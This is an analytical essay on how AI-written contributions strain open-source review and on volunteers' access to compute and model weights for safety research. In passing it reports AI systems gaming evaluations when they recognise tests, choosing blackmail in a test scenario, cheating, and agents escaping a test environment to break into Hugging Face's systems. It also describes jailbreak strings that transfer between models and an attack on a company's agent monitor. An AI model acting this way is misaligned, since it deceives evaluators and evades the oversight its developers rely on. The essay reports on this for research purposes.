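Jia Tan spent two years making plausible contributions. A language model can now write one in minutes, while a person may need hours to check it. Curl began paying for security reports in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 in rewards for reports of 87 real vulnerabilities. Then people began submitting AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg first tried requiring reporters to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. He also banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed them publicly, which helped a little. He stopped offering rewards at the end of January 2026.

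Other maintainers restricted who could contribute. In January 2026 the developers of the drawing program tldraw announced that they would automatically close code changes from outsiders. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a system called Vouch that lets a project accept work only from people a trusted person has vouched for. Such rules save reviewers' time but make it harder for unknown newcomers to start.

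The reports curl received soon improved. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) says that fake reports were no longer a problem and that 15 to 16 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The end of the rewards may have helped, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models were also getting better and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

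Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each issue takes hours to days and that better reports take longer to assess. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, according to his newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026). At three hours each, those reports would keep nearly four people busy full-time. Stenberg also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI.

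Curl then opened the checking to outsiders. Since 26 October 2026, people have had to submit vulnerability reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them and write fixes. More than 90 percent of recent submissions were below high severity. Benkler had suggested this remedy, peer production of the integration work, in 2002. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that attackers can also read the reports and that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share the work.

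In November Anthropic sent curl the results of an automated scan, which listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

So 91 percent of the findings identified a real problem, but the scan had classified only 11 percent correctly. The "completely wrong" report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The value of each accepted item also matters as much as the share that is correct. Many of the bugs were theoretical and no user had ever encountered them, and Stenberg was considering whether to leave the programme if later scans were similar.

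In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) argues that "slop spam" now threatens peer production in general. He compares it to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so many requests that it can no longer serve anyone. Slop spam overloads integration in the same way. His examples include Wikipedia's ban on nearly all contributions written with language models, and more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025. He also worries that reviewers will lose enthusiasm, though he grants that AI has made some groundbreaking contributions.

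Curl's experience supports what Williams says about the overload but not about the slop. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports are typically accurate, though much too long, and that ignoring them would leave users exposed. Filtering out bad work does little when there is too much good work to review, so a project in that position needs more reviewers or a way to review with less effort.

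AI can make some reviewing easier. People who report bugs now often attach a small program that triggers the fault, so a maintainer can confirm the problem quickly. Writing that program used to be one of the hardest parts of reporting a bug. Curl also uses AI to review code, and Inspect Evals has Claude read new submissions. Stenberg finds the models much weaker at deciding whether a bug is a security risk. A model reviewing safety research could similarly rerun an ablation or find an error in the statistics, yet misjudge whether the experiment supports the conclusion. If the same model helped write the paper, it may also repeat its own mistakes in the review.

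Safety forums have tried to make authors do more of the checking. Under LessWrong's 2025 policy, people who write with AI must spend at least one minute on every 50 words and leave out anything they have not verified or do not understand. Moderators cannot watch people do this, so the rule depends on honesty, as curl's declarations did. It would be easier to enforce a rule requiring every interpretability claim to come with code that reruns its ablations and controls. A reviewer could run that code at home for a small model, but somebody would have to provide the processors for a large one.

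## Paying for and sharing computing power

In 2002 Benkler listed cheap, widely owned equipment as one of his conditions for peer production. In 2004 he argued that people can sometimes share the equipment too.

### Sharing spare capacity

In *Sharing Nicely* (2004), Benkler called equipment that is both lumpy and mid-grained "shareable goods." Lumpy equipment comes only in units of a certain size. For example, nobody can buy a third of a personal computer. Equipment is mid-grained when many private people own it and most of them leave some of its capacity unused. A steam engine is lumpy, but it was never mid-grained because too few people could afford one. Whether equipment is mid-grained depends on wealth as much as technology. In 2004, personal computers were mid-grained in the United States, but most people in Bangladesh couldn't afford one.

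SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, used the spare capacity of about 4.5 million people's computers. When an owner stopped typing, a screen saver downloaded a piece of a recording, analysed it and sent back the result. In the summer of 2003 the project performed more than 54 trillion calculations a second, compared with 35.9 trillion for the fastest conventional supercomputer, Japan's Earth Simulator. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, had 572,000 processors from 272,000 people that November, with about a fifth of them active at any moment.

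Almost all of these owners gave their capacity away. Benkler argues that arranging a sale would have been too much trouble for the sums involved, as with small pieces of labour. Only two of the nearly sixty projects he looked at paid per contribution. In SETI@home's own poll, 58 percent of users said their main reason for taking part was the good of humanity, 17 percent said it was keeping their computers productive, and just over 5 percent said it was recognition.

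Volunteer computing later grew much larger. Early in the covid pandemic in 2020, Folding@home became the first computing system to pass a billion billion calculations a second. More than a million people contributed, and their machines simulated a total of 0.1 seconds of movement in the virus's proteins.

But the processors in data centres have improved too. The H100, an Nvidia processor that AI researchers commonly use, has a peak speed of about 67 trillion calculations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That is roughly the speed of all of SETI@home in September 2004. The H100 is more than ten times faster in the less precise arithmetic that is good enough for AI.

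An H100 is also a poor candidate for sharing. It costs tens of thousands of dollars, so its owner has a strong reason to keep it busy and can easily sell the spare hours. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put the price of an H100 at $2.50 an hour in *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI models plan experiments. Benkler expected people to share capacity that was too much trouble to sell, and cloud companies have removed most of that trouble. Gaming cards, which typically have up to 24 gigabytes of memory, remain mid-grained, and their owners leave them idle for most of the day, but large models are hard to run on them.

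### Splitting a model between homes

The computers in SETI@home never had to communicate with one another. Each received about a third of a megabyte of radio recordings and could work on it for hours, so coordinating them cost almost nothing. Benkler gives the example of a problem of 100 calculations, which one fast computer can solve alone or two slower ones can split. Splitting it saves money as long as coordinating the two slower computers costs less than the faster one would.

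A language model is much harder to split across computers because each layer needs the output of the layer before it. When writing text, the model must also run every layer for one token (a word or part of a word) before starting the next. Suppose 32 home computers each hold a few layers, and a message between two of them takes 50 milliseconds. The messages alone then take 1.6 seconds per token, or about 27 minutes for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Messages between processors in a data centre take a tiny fraction of that time.

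Petals, a system that Alexander Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022, works this way. Each volunteer's machine loads some of a model's layers, and a user's text passes from one machine to the next. It ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second. At that speed, an agent that needs 100,000 tokens for a task would take about 28 hours, which rules out most of the agent evaluations described earlier.

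Petals is better suited to interpretability work, because users can read the activations, which commercial services hide. A researcher who only wants to record how a model processes an existing text can also send all the text's tokens through each layer together, so the data passes along the chain of volunteers' machines once instead of once per token. But the researcher has to trust the volunteers, since a faulty or malicious machine could return the wrong activations.

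Training is harder to spread across machines than either of these uses. Machines that train a model together normally exchange updates about as large as the model after every step. For a model with ten billion parameters at two bytes each, a 20-gigabyte update would take 27 minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that machines can instead train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results.

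The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Thirty suppliers of computing power took part, with up to 14 machines on three continents running at once, and the method cut the traffic between them about 400-fold. But each machine contained eight H100s, and renting one machine at $2.50 an hour per processor would cost $480 a day. The run linked data centres that already had suitable equipment, so it does little to help someone with a gaming card take part.

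### The memory a large model needs

Open-weight models cost nothing to download, and UK AISI lists among their benefits that people can run them "only at the cost of compute". For the largest models, that cost begins with memory, because the weights have to be loaded before anything else can happen. The amount is easy to work out:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

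GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has about 745 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 745 gigabytes. Holding them would take 32 gaming cards of 24 gigabytes, with almost no room left for the activations. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would halve the number of cards to 16, but would also make the model slightly different from the one other people use.

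Models have grown since then. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights would need 117 gaming cards. Large models can also be slow to download. Tencent's Hy4 Preview has 770 billion parameters. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes, which is close to what the formula predicts for 16 bits and would take about 35 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection.

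Running these models takes less computing than their size suggests. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), uses only 40 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through a small part of the network, so GLM-5 does roughly the arithmetic of a 40-billion-parameter model. The whole model still has to stay in memory because the next token may need a different part.

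Researchers at UK AISI tested vLLM-Lens, their free program for reading and changing activations in large open-weight models. They ran three probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of lying, on 371 role-playing examples. The costs in the last column assume $2.50 per H100-hour.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | H100s | Time (min:sec) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 | $0.16 |
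| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 | $2.24 |
| GLM-5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 | $4.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 | $2.96 |

For a short experiment on a very large model, getting access to the hardware is a bigger obstacle than paying for the time. The evaluation on GLM-5 took less than six minutes and less than $5 of processor time. Even if setup and mistakes made it ten times as expensive, many hobbyists could afford it. But it ran on 20 H100s in five linked machines, which would cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy. People can rent such a cluster, but they usually have to rent it for longer than the experiment takes, and they need to know how to make the machines work together.

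Better software can make up for some missing hardware. On a model with 30 billion parameters, vLLM-Lens was eight times as fast as a standard library and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular interpretability tool. Its developers had tuned it on the same cluster, which may have favored it, and a planned version of a rival tool, NNsight, was about as fast on a single processor. For a researcher with a fixed number of processors, an eightfold speedup is worth as much as eight times the hardware. Software is also nonrival, so one team's work can help everyone do more with the processors they have. Writing faster software is probably the most valuable way for volunteers without large machines to add to the supply of compute.

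Training interpretability tools takes far more computing power than using them, and software has not made it cheap. Someone has to pay for the training before others can use the finished tools. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15 percent as much compute as training the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which would take 57 years to download over a 100-megabit connection. The largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GLM-5.

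### What small models can show

People who rely on their own equipment mostly study small models, so the value of their work depends on how closely small models resemble large ones. In early 2026, Read and colleagues in UK AISI's Model Transparency team looked for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, and evaluation gaming, where it behaves differently as a result. They found signs of gaming in GLM-5 and of awareness in Kimi K2.5, but did not find the same in smaller models.

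When Kimi K2.5 was given an opportunity to blackmail someone in a test scenario, its output mentioned that it might be in a test in about a quarter of the runs. Blackmail was about as common in those runs as in the others. A researcher who could afford only small models might have concluded that there was nothing to investigate.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for small models. Its experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and so fit on one gaming card. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that separates test-like prompts from ordinary use. Pushing the activations along that direction changed the model's behaviour on three different tasks, while random pushes of the same size produced none of these effects. The push also modestly lowered the model's general accuracy.

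The two findings are compatible, because a small model can represent the difference between a test and ordinary use without acting on it unprompted. A positive result in a small model therefore gives researchers something to look for in a large one, but a negative result is much less informative. Size may not explain why GLM-5 differed from the smaller models, since their training also differed.

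Researchers can save money by developing a method on a small model and confirming it on a large one. At the prices in the table above, 500 trial runs on Gemma 3 27B would cost about $82, and ten final runs on GLM-5 about $48. UK AISI's researchers did something similar when they took Anthropic's method for suppressing evaluation awareness and repeated it on GLM-5. *From 8B to Frontier* describes a project that studied blackmail first by models with eight billion parameters and then by frontier models. A rapid grant from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety, paid for the work on frontier models. The grant could not buy access to the full reasoning of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's API does not show.

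### Who has supplied the machines

The largest open projects have relied on hardware they did not own. The BigScience Workshop, whose thousand contributors built BLOOM, trained the model on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Training used 384 Nvidia A100 processors for about three and a half months in 2022, or roughly a million processor-hours. French public agencies provided the time through a grant worth an estimated €3 million. If the contributors, who were already working for free, had paid for it themselves, each would have owed about €3,000.

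EleutherAI, which also maintains the evaluation harness, began as an online chat group in 2020 and had no machines of its own. Google let the group use its processors for early models. The cloud company CoreWeave supplied the hardware for GPT-NeoX-20B, and the start-up Stability AI supplied it for Pythia, a family of models EleutherAI designed to study how language models learn. The group chose its own research, but each project needed a company willing to supply the computing power.

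Marin, an open laboratory that researchers at Stanford University launched in 2025, also uses processors from Google. It opens up the research process more than the others do. Anyone can propose an experiment on GitHub, where other people discuss the design. If Marin approves the code, it runs the experiment on its own cluster, and the public can watch the results as they come in. A newcomer with only a laptop can therefore contribute an idea for a large training run.

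In all of these projects people chose their own tasks, as Benkler's model requires, while governments and companies provided the machines. Benkler predicted this division of labour in 2004. He wrote that firms and states take on work that needs large and expensive equipment to be effective, because they can raise the money. His example was radio. It had many amateur and non-commercial broadcasters in the early 1920s, but by the end of the decade it belonged mostly to a few commercial networks, partly because good transmitters had become expensive.

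### One shared copy of a model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is the closest thing American interpretability researchers have to a public laboratory. It has a grant from the US National Science Foundation and a development team at Northeastern University in Boston. It runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, using nodes with Nvidia's H200 and A40 processors.

Ordinary supercomputers give each user a block of machines for a period of time. If a hundred researchers wanted to study GLM-5 in this way, each would need 20 processors and would have to load a separate copy. As NDIF's *The Fabric* explains, NDIF keeps models loaded and lets many people use the same copy at once. An experiment runs like this:

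1. The researcher writes a short program with NNsight, NDIF's free software, saying which activations to record and which to change.
2. NNsight sends these instructions to the machine that holds the model.
3. That machine runs the model, makes the changes and returns the recorded values.

A job may last only a fraction of a second. Researchers can test the same program on a small model at home before they send it to a large one, and people who don't write code can run experiments through a website called Workbench.

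Sharing can save a lot of money. Suppose an organisation rented 20 H100s to keep one copy of GLM-5 available. At $2.50 an hour each, they would cost $1,200 a day, or $438,000 a year. If every job took as long as UK AISI's probe evaluation, the copy could complete about 250 jobs a day at less than $5 each. With only ten jobs a day, each would cost $120. So the arrangement needs an institution to commit the money and a large group of users, who can be volunteers, to make it worthwhile.

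NDIF fits Benkler's model well because researchers choose their own experiments, but it isn't open to everyone. Its publicly funded machines are for education and research users with a US affiliation or an American collaborator. A researcher in Lagos with neither can download NNsight, but has to find hardware to run it on.

### Deciding who gets the next hour

Sharing a loaded model reduces the need for rationing but does not end it. Benkler noted that communities sometimes manage expensive equipment together, such as irrigation systems and dams. When they do, they tend to act like firms and states, with quotas, officials who enforce the rules and procedures for settling disputes. Lobster fishers in Maine, whose work takes far less capital, manage with looser arrangements.

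Suppose that a shared centre has 1,000 H100-hours a month and 100 people want them. The simplest rule is to give everyone ten hours, which would be enough for five of UK AISI's probe evaluations on GLM-5 if the centre could lend each person 20 H100s for half an hour. Equal shares require no judgement about whose idea is best. However, they rule out any project larger than the share, such as an experiment that takes 40 H100-hours, and they encourage people to register twice to get more time.

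An open queue can handle projects of different sizes. It works well for short jobs such as NDIF's, because nobody has to wait long. But one user can submit thousands of jobs and hold up everyone else, which is much easier when an AI agent writes and submits them. Many supercomputers therefore lower the priority of people who have recently used a lot of computing time. This keeps access fair, but it doesn't favor important experiments over careless ones.

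Peer review can favour important experiments, but reviewers' time costs money too. If three reviewers each spend two hours on a proposal, at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for expert researchers, the review costs $714, enough to rent an H100 for 286 hours. Reviewing a request for 50 hours this carefully would therefore cost nearly six times as much as the computing. For a request of 10,000 hours, worth $25,000, the review would add less than 3 percent to the cost.

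It makes sense, then, to approve small requests with hardly any review and save the reviewers for large ones. ACCESS, the American programme that allocates time on Delta and other public supercomputers, does roughly this, requiring little more than a short description for its smallest grants and a full proposal for its largest. Marin's public reviews may be worth the effort even for medium-sized experiments, because the discussion can improve the design before the experiment runs.

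Any form of review also gives up some of the freedom to work without permission that Benkler valued in peer production. Someone with an unpopular idea can pursue it on a home computer but has to persuade a committee before using a large cluster. Reviewers will sometimes reject an idea that would have worked, and nobody will find out that they were wrong. A centre could limit the damage by setting aside some of its computing hours for a lottery among technically sound proposals.

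### When AI models design the experiments

Benkler assumes that human talent is the main scarce input, but that assumption is weaker if AI models can design the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn set out to measure how well models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them.

The study posed eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test acted as the researcher and described each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. The best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

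The score is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Each problem had only a few human attempts, so the experts' best result is probably some way below what the best researcher in the field could have done.

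The costs differed even more than the results:

| | Human expert | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of one attempt | $9,123 | $282 |
| 40 hours on an H100 at $2.50 | $100 | $100 |
| Processor time as a share of the cost | 1% | 35% |

Nearly all the money spent on a human expert's work goes to salary, as one would expect from Benkler's theory. When Opus 5.5 does the work, almost none of the money pays for human talent. About a third pays for the experiments, and most of the rest goes to fees for using AI models, which largely pay for processors too.

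This could help volunteers a great deal. For $10,000, a small group could pay for one expert attempt or 35 attempts by Opus 5.5. A person with a good question but little experience designing experiments could investigate it over a weekend. Someone with a full-time job could supervise several projects in the evenings, whereas Benkler's volunteers were limited by the hours they could work themselves. The whole benchmark ran on one H100 at a time, so this work doesn't require a cluster.

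But companies can use the same models. A team's progress depends roughly on its compute multiplied by how efficiently it uses that compute. If a volunteer group has 40 processor-hours and a company has 40,000, the company leads by a factor of 1,000. Being five times as good at choosing experiments would let the volunteers cut that lead to a factor of 200, but it would return to 1,000 if both sides let the same model choose. Models that give everyone the same skill therefore remove what used to be the volunteers' best way of making up for a lack of hardware.

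A company may also use its newest model before releasing it. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, a six-month head start would make the company's experiments four times as efficient as those of outsiders, before counting its extra hardware. (The multiplier measures how much sooner one experiment after another reaches a result on the same machine, so the gain from running many experiments side by side could be larger or smaller.)

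This applies to safety research to the extent that the research resembles the benchmark, where software could score every result quickly and precisely. Interpretability researchers usually have no such score. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and gave the models only a general description of the goal. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, but it was in the expected direction.

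The models were also less careful about chance results, a weakness that matters for safety work. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A group using such a model to search for signs of deception could easily mistake noise for a discovery. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions.

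Models were weaker still at judging which safety projects are worth doing. In August 2026 Anthropic published TASTE, a test of 92 pairs of research proposals that experienced safety researchers had compared. Other researchers agreed with their preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time when it reasoned at length and 48 percent, about chance, when it reasoned briefly. The judgement is difficult for people too, since researchers had agreed little more often than chance until they discussed the proposals.

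For now, volunteers can contribute most by choosing neglected questions and checking whether the answers hold up. Choosing a question takes almost no processor time, but checking an answer takes several repeat runs, so the checker needs more processor time than the person who made the original claim.

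## Access to model weights and company records

Nobody can rent a closed model's weights the way anyone with enough money can rent more processors. Benkler argued that people outside a firm can work on what it owns only under a contract, which the firm will offer only if it expects to gain more than the arrangements cost.

An AI company that gives an outsider access to its model weights or records risks a leak. It also risks embarrassment if the outsider finds a fault. More serious faults would cause more embarrassment, so a company may have the least reason to admit the people whose findings would matter most to the public.

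### Six levels of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Some of the researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to a suitable model. The paper divides access into sampling a model's output, fine-tuning the model (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying them, and seeing information about how the developer made it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) drew up a similar scale for auditors in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The table combines the two and gives one new question that researchers can answer at each level.

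| Level | What the outsider gets | A question it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | The model's replies | Will the model carry out a harmful request? |
| Token probabilities | The chance of each possible next token | How likely is a harmful reply that is too rare to show up in samples? |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further | Did safety training remove a dangerous skill or only hide it? |
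| Activations | The model's intermediate numbers | Does the model recognise a test when its reply gives no sign of it? |
| Full weights | A copy to run, alter and keep | Does a safety finding hold when strangers repeat it without the company's help? |
| Training records | Data, logs, scoring rules and earlier versions | Why did the model come to behave this way? |

Token probabilities help because a model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole reply is

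P(reply) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a tester who sees only text needs about 300,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. A tester with token probabilities can calculate the figure by running the model over the reply once. The result covers only one wording of the reply, so the total risk may be higher.

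Access to activations has become more important as models have got better at recognising tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Outsiders don't need their own copy of the weights for most of this work. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a company runs an outsider's code on its own servers and returns the results. The outsider can do anything that full access to the model would allow, except copy the weights. But without a copy, outsiders can't repeat the experiment after the company withdraws the model or ends the arrangement.

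Casper and colleagues consider text output a poor basis for an audit because testers can try only a tiny part of all possible prompts, and a developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that text access is the minimum an audit needs, since it works on any kind of model and shows how the system actually behaves.

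Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access adds. They trained small networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the target model each probe could see, how many queries it got and how large it was. The answer depended on the job:

- To estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access.
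- To catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four open-weight language models, the first hidden layer the probe could see made the crucial difference. With kinds of lies that were not in the probe's training data, deeper access did not always help.

The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had built, so they are weak evidence about frontier models. Other auditing methods might do better with the same access. Still, the experiments suggest that outsiders can sometimes make up for shallow access by asking more questions, though not when they suspect the company of faking the answers.

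Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data uncovered it, while a team with only text access failed. The game doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful team had both.

### What companies offered outsiders in 2026

Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" for trusted outsiders. Users would see token probabilities, fine-tune models, compare related models of different sizes and keep using an old version after a newer one came out. Three years later, the main public programmes mostly offer cheaper use of the ordinary products. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that were open to academic or non-profit researchers in September 2026. OpenAI ran two and Anthropic four. Five of these six gave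 credits or user accounts, which let researchers use a model more but don't give them deeper access to it. The sixth, for life-science organisations, gave a mixture.

Grants of credits can be small. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* listed a standard grant of $1,000 in credits, sometimes more, from Anthropic's programme for safety researchers. That would roughly cover one agent's run through the eight benchmarks, whose median cost was about $800. It also reported that OpenAI let the public fine-tune some models through its interface, which is deeper access than text alone.

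Half of the ten programmes accepted only certain types of institution, which is a problem for volunteers who work alone. Researchers who belong to an institution can face delays. Lavinda, a chemist, received 25 accounts for a research team at a university that required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request for a review, there was an automatic ticket but no real answer. This is only one case. Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access lasted, so researchers may not know how much of it they are losing while they wait.

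Organisations that companies invite to test models get more access. They may receive a model before its release, or a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, but they often have little time to test it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

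A few evaluators have worked inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such visit, in March 2026. One employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to work on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

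By November METR had also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). These visits give participants access to company records that no public programme offers, but only a few people can take part.

Companies have widened access faster for cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to a restricted model, Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. These arrangements let organisations use a powerful model to find faults in software. A version with fewer refusals gives researchers only part of what they need to study the model itself, because they also need data such as its activations.

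### Open-weight models as a substitute

Anyone without access to a closed model's weights can study an open-weight model instead, if they have the hardware to run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. By late 2026 open models were still some months behind, and the leading companies also had stronger models they had not released.

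AI models can improve a great deal in a few months. On ARC-AGI-3, the best standard score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent between March and September 2026. Open models are therefore a good substitute for closed ones when researchers study problems that closed models already had last year, but they are poorly suited to studying an ability that has only just appeared.

A finding is most likely to carry over from an open model to a closed one if the two share its cause. Nearly all large language models are transformers and learn from similar collections of text. Findings are more likely still to carry over between models that share more of their training. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to search for strings of characters that made them answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on closed models. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 in nearly 88 percent of cases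 but on Claude 2 in only about 2 percent. One of the open models had learned from conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why the strings worked so much better on GPT-3.5.

Replication across model families makes a finding more convincing, because families differ in design and training data. A rough guide is Laplace's rule of succession. If an effect has appeared in all k families that researchers tested, and they had no idea beforehand how common it was, the probability that it appears in the next family is

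(k + 1)/(k + 2).

The rule gives 67 percent after one family and 88 percent after six, but it assumes that the next family resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble one another. A frontier model may be far larger, and its developer may have trained it in ways that no open project has tried.

Findings about safeguards are the least likely to transfer from open-weight models to closed ones. A company can filter a closed model's inputs and outputs, while someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without any filter. An attack that succeeds on a model alone may therefore fail against a product with filters. When it does, a tester who can only send prompts and read responses can't tell whether a filter or the model stopped it.

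Researchers could also lose access to the open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (July 2026) quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who was "very worried" about researchers being cut off from Chinese models. Many of the large models that outsiders can study, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, are Chinese.

### Peer production on a company's terms

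Peer production can also happen inside a firm. Benkler's example is Eureka, a system for Xerox's photocopier technicians. When the manual did not solve a problem, a technician posted a question, a colleague suggested a fix and experienced technicians reviewed it. Contributors received credit by name rather than extra pay. Benkler calls this proprietary peer production because only Xerox's technicians could take part and the firm owned the system.

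The interpretability tools that AI companies release are more open than Eureka. Anyone can use them and keep the results, but the company decides where the work starts.

Anthropic's circuit-tracing software, released in May 2025, draws attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that contributed to one answer and how strongly each influenced the next. The software uses transcoders, separate networks that imitate part of a model's computation with features that are easier to interpret. A researcher can change a feature's value and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

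Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) demonstrated circuit tracing on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, small models from Google and Meta, and invited outsiders to study several graphs that nobody had analysed yet. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the software, and Neuronpedia's team built a website for it. The transcoders for Gemma came from Gemma Scope, which Anthropic's rival Google DeepMind had released for free. People outside both companies have since built on the fellows' tools. Michael Kenney, for example, searched for recurring patterns in diagrams of a model's internal steps.

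Google DeepMind followed with Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and users can browse the features on Neuronpedia. A volunteer group could hardly have made it, because it required storing about 110 petabytes of data. But Google chose to cover its own open models, which made them the easiest for others to study.

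According to The Bleeding Edge's *Episode Briefing W19* (2026), Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, to catch a cheating model and to find the cause of a language fault in Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders such as Caleb DeLeeuw and Francesco Zaffino could not repeat that work on Claude, so they extended the method to other models instead.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens gave outsiders more choice of which models to study, because fitting a lens to a new model takes far less work than making something like Gemma Scope 2. (A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.) Neuronpedia soon had lenses for dozens of models, and the outsiders who got poor results with the method on small models could choose those models themselves.

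Outsiders can criticise a company's tool and extend it to almost any open-weight model, but they can't apply it to Claude or Gemini, the models the companies sell. When a company finds something in its own model, outsiders can check whether the method works on other models, but not the finding itself.

### A finding from Google's training records

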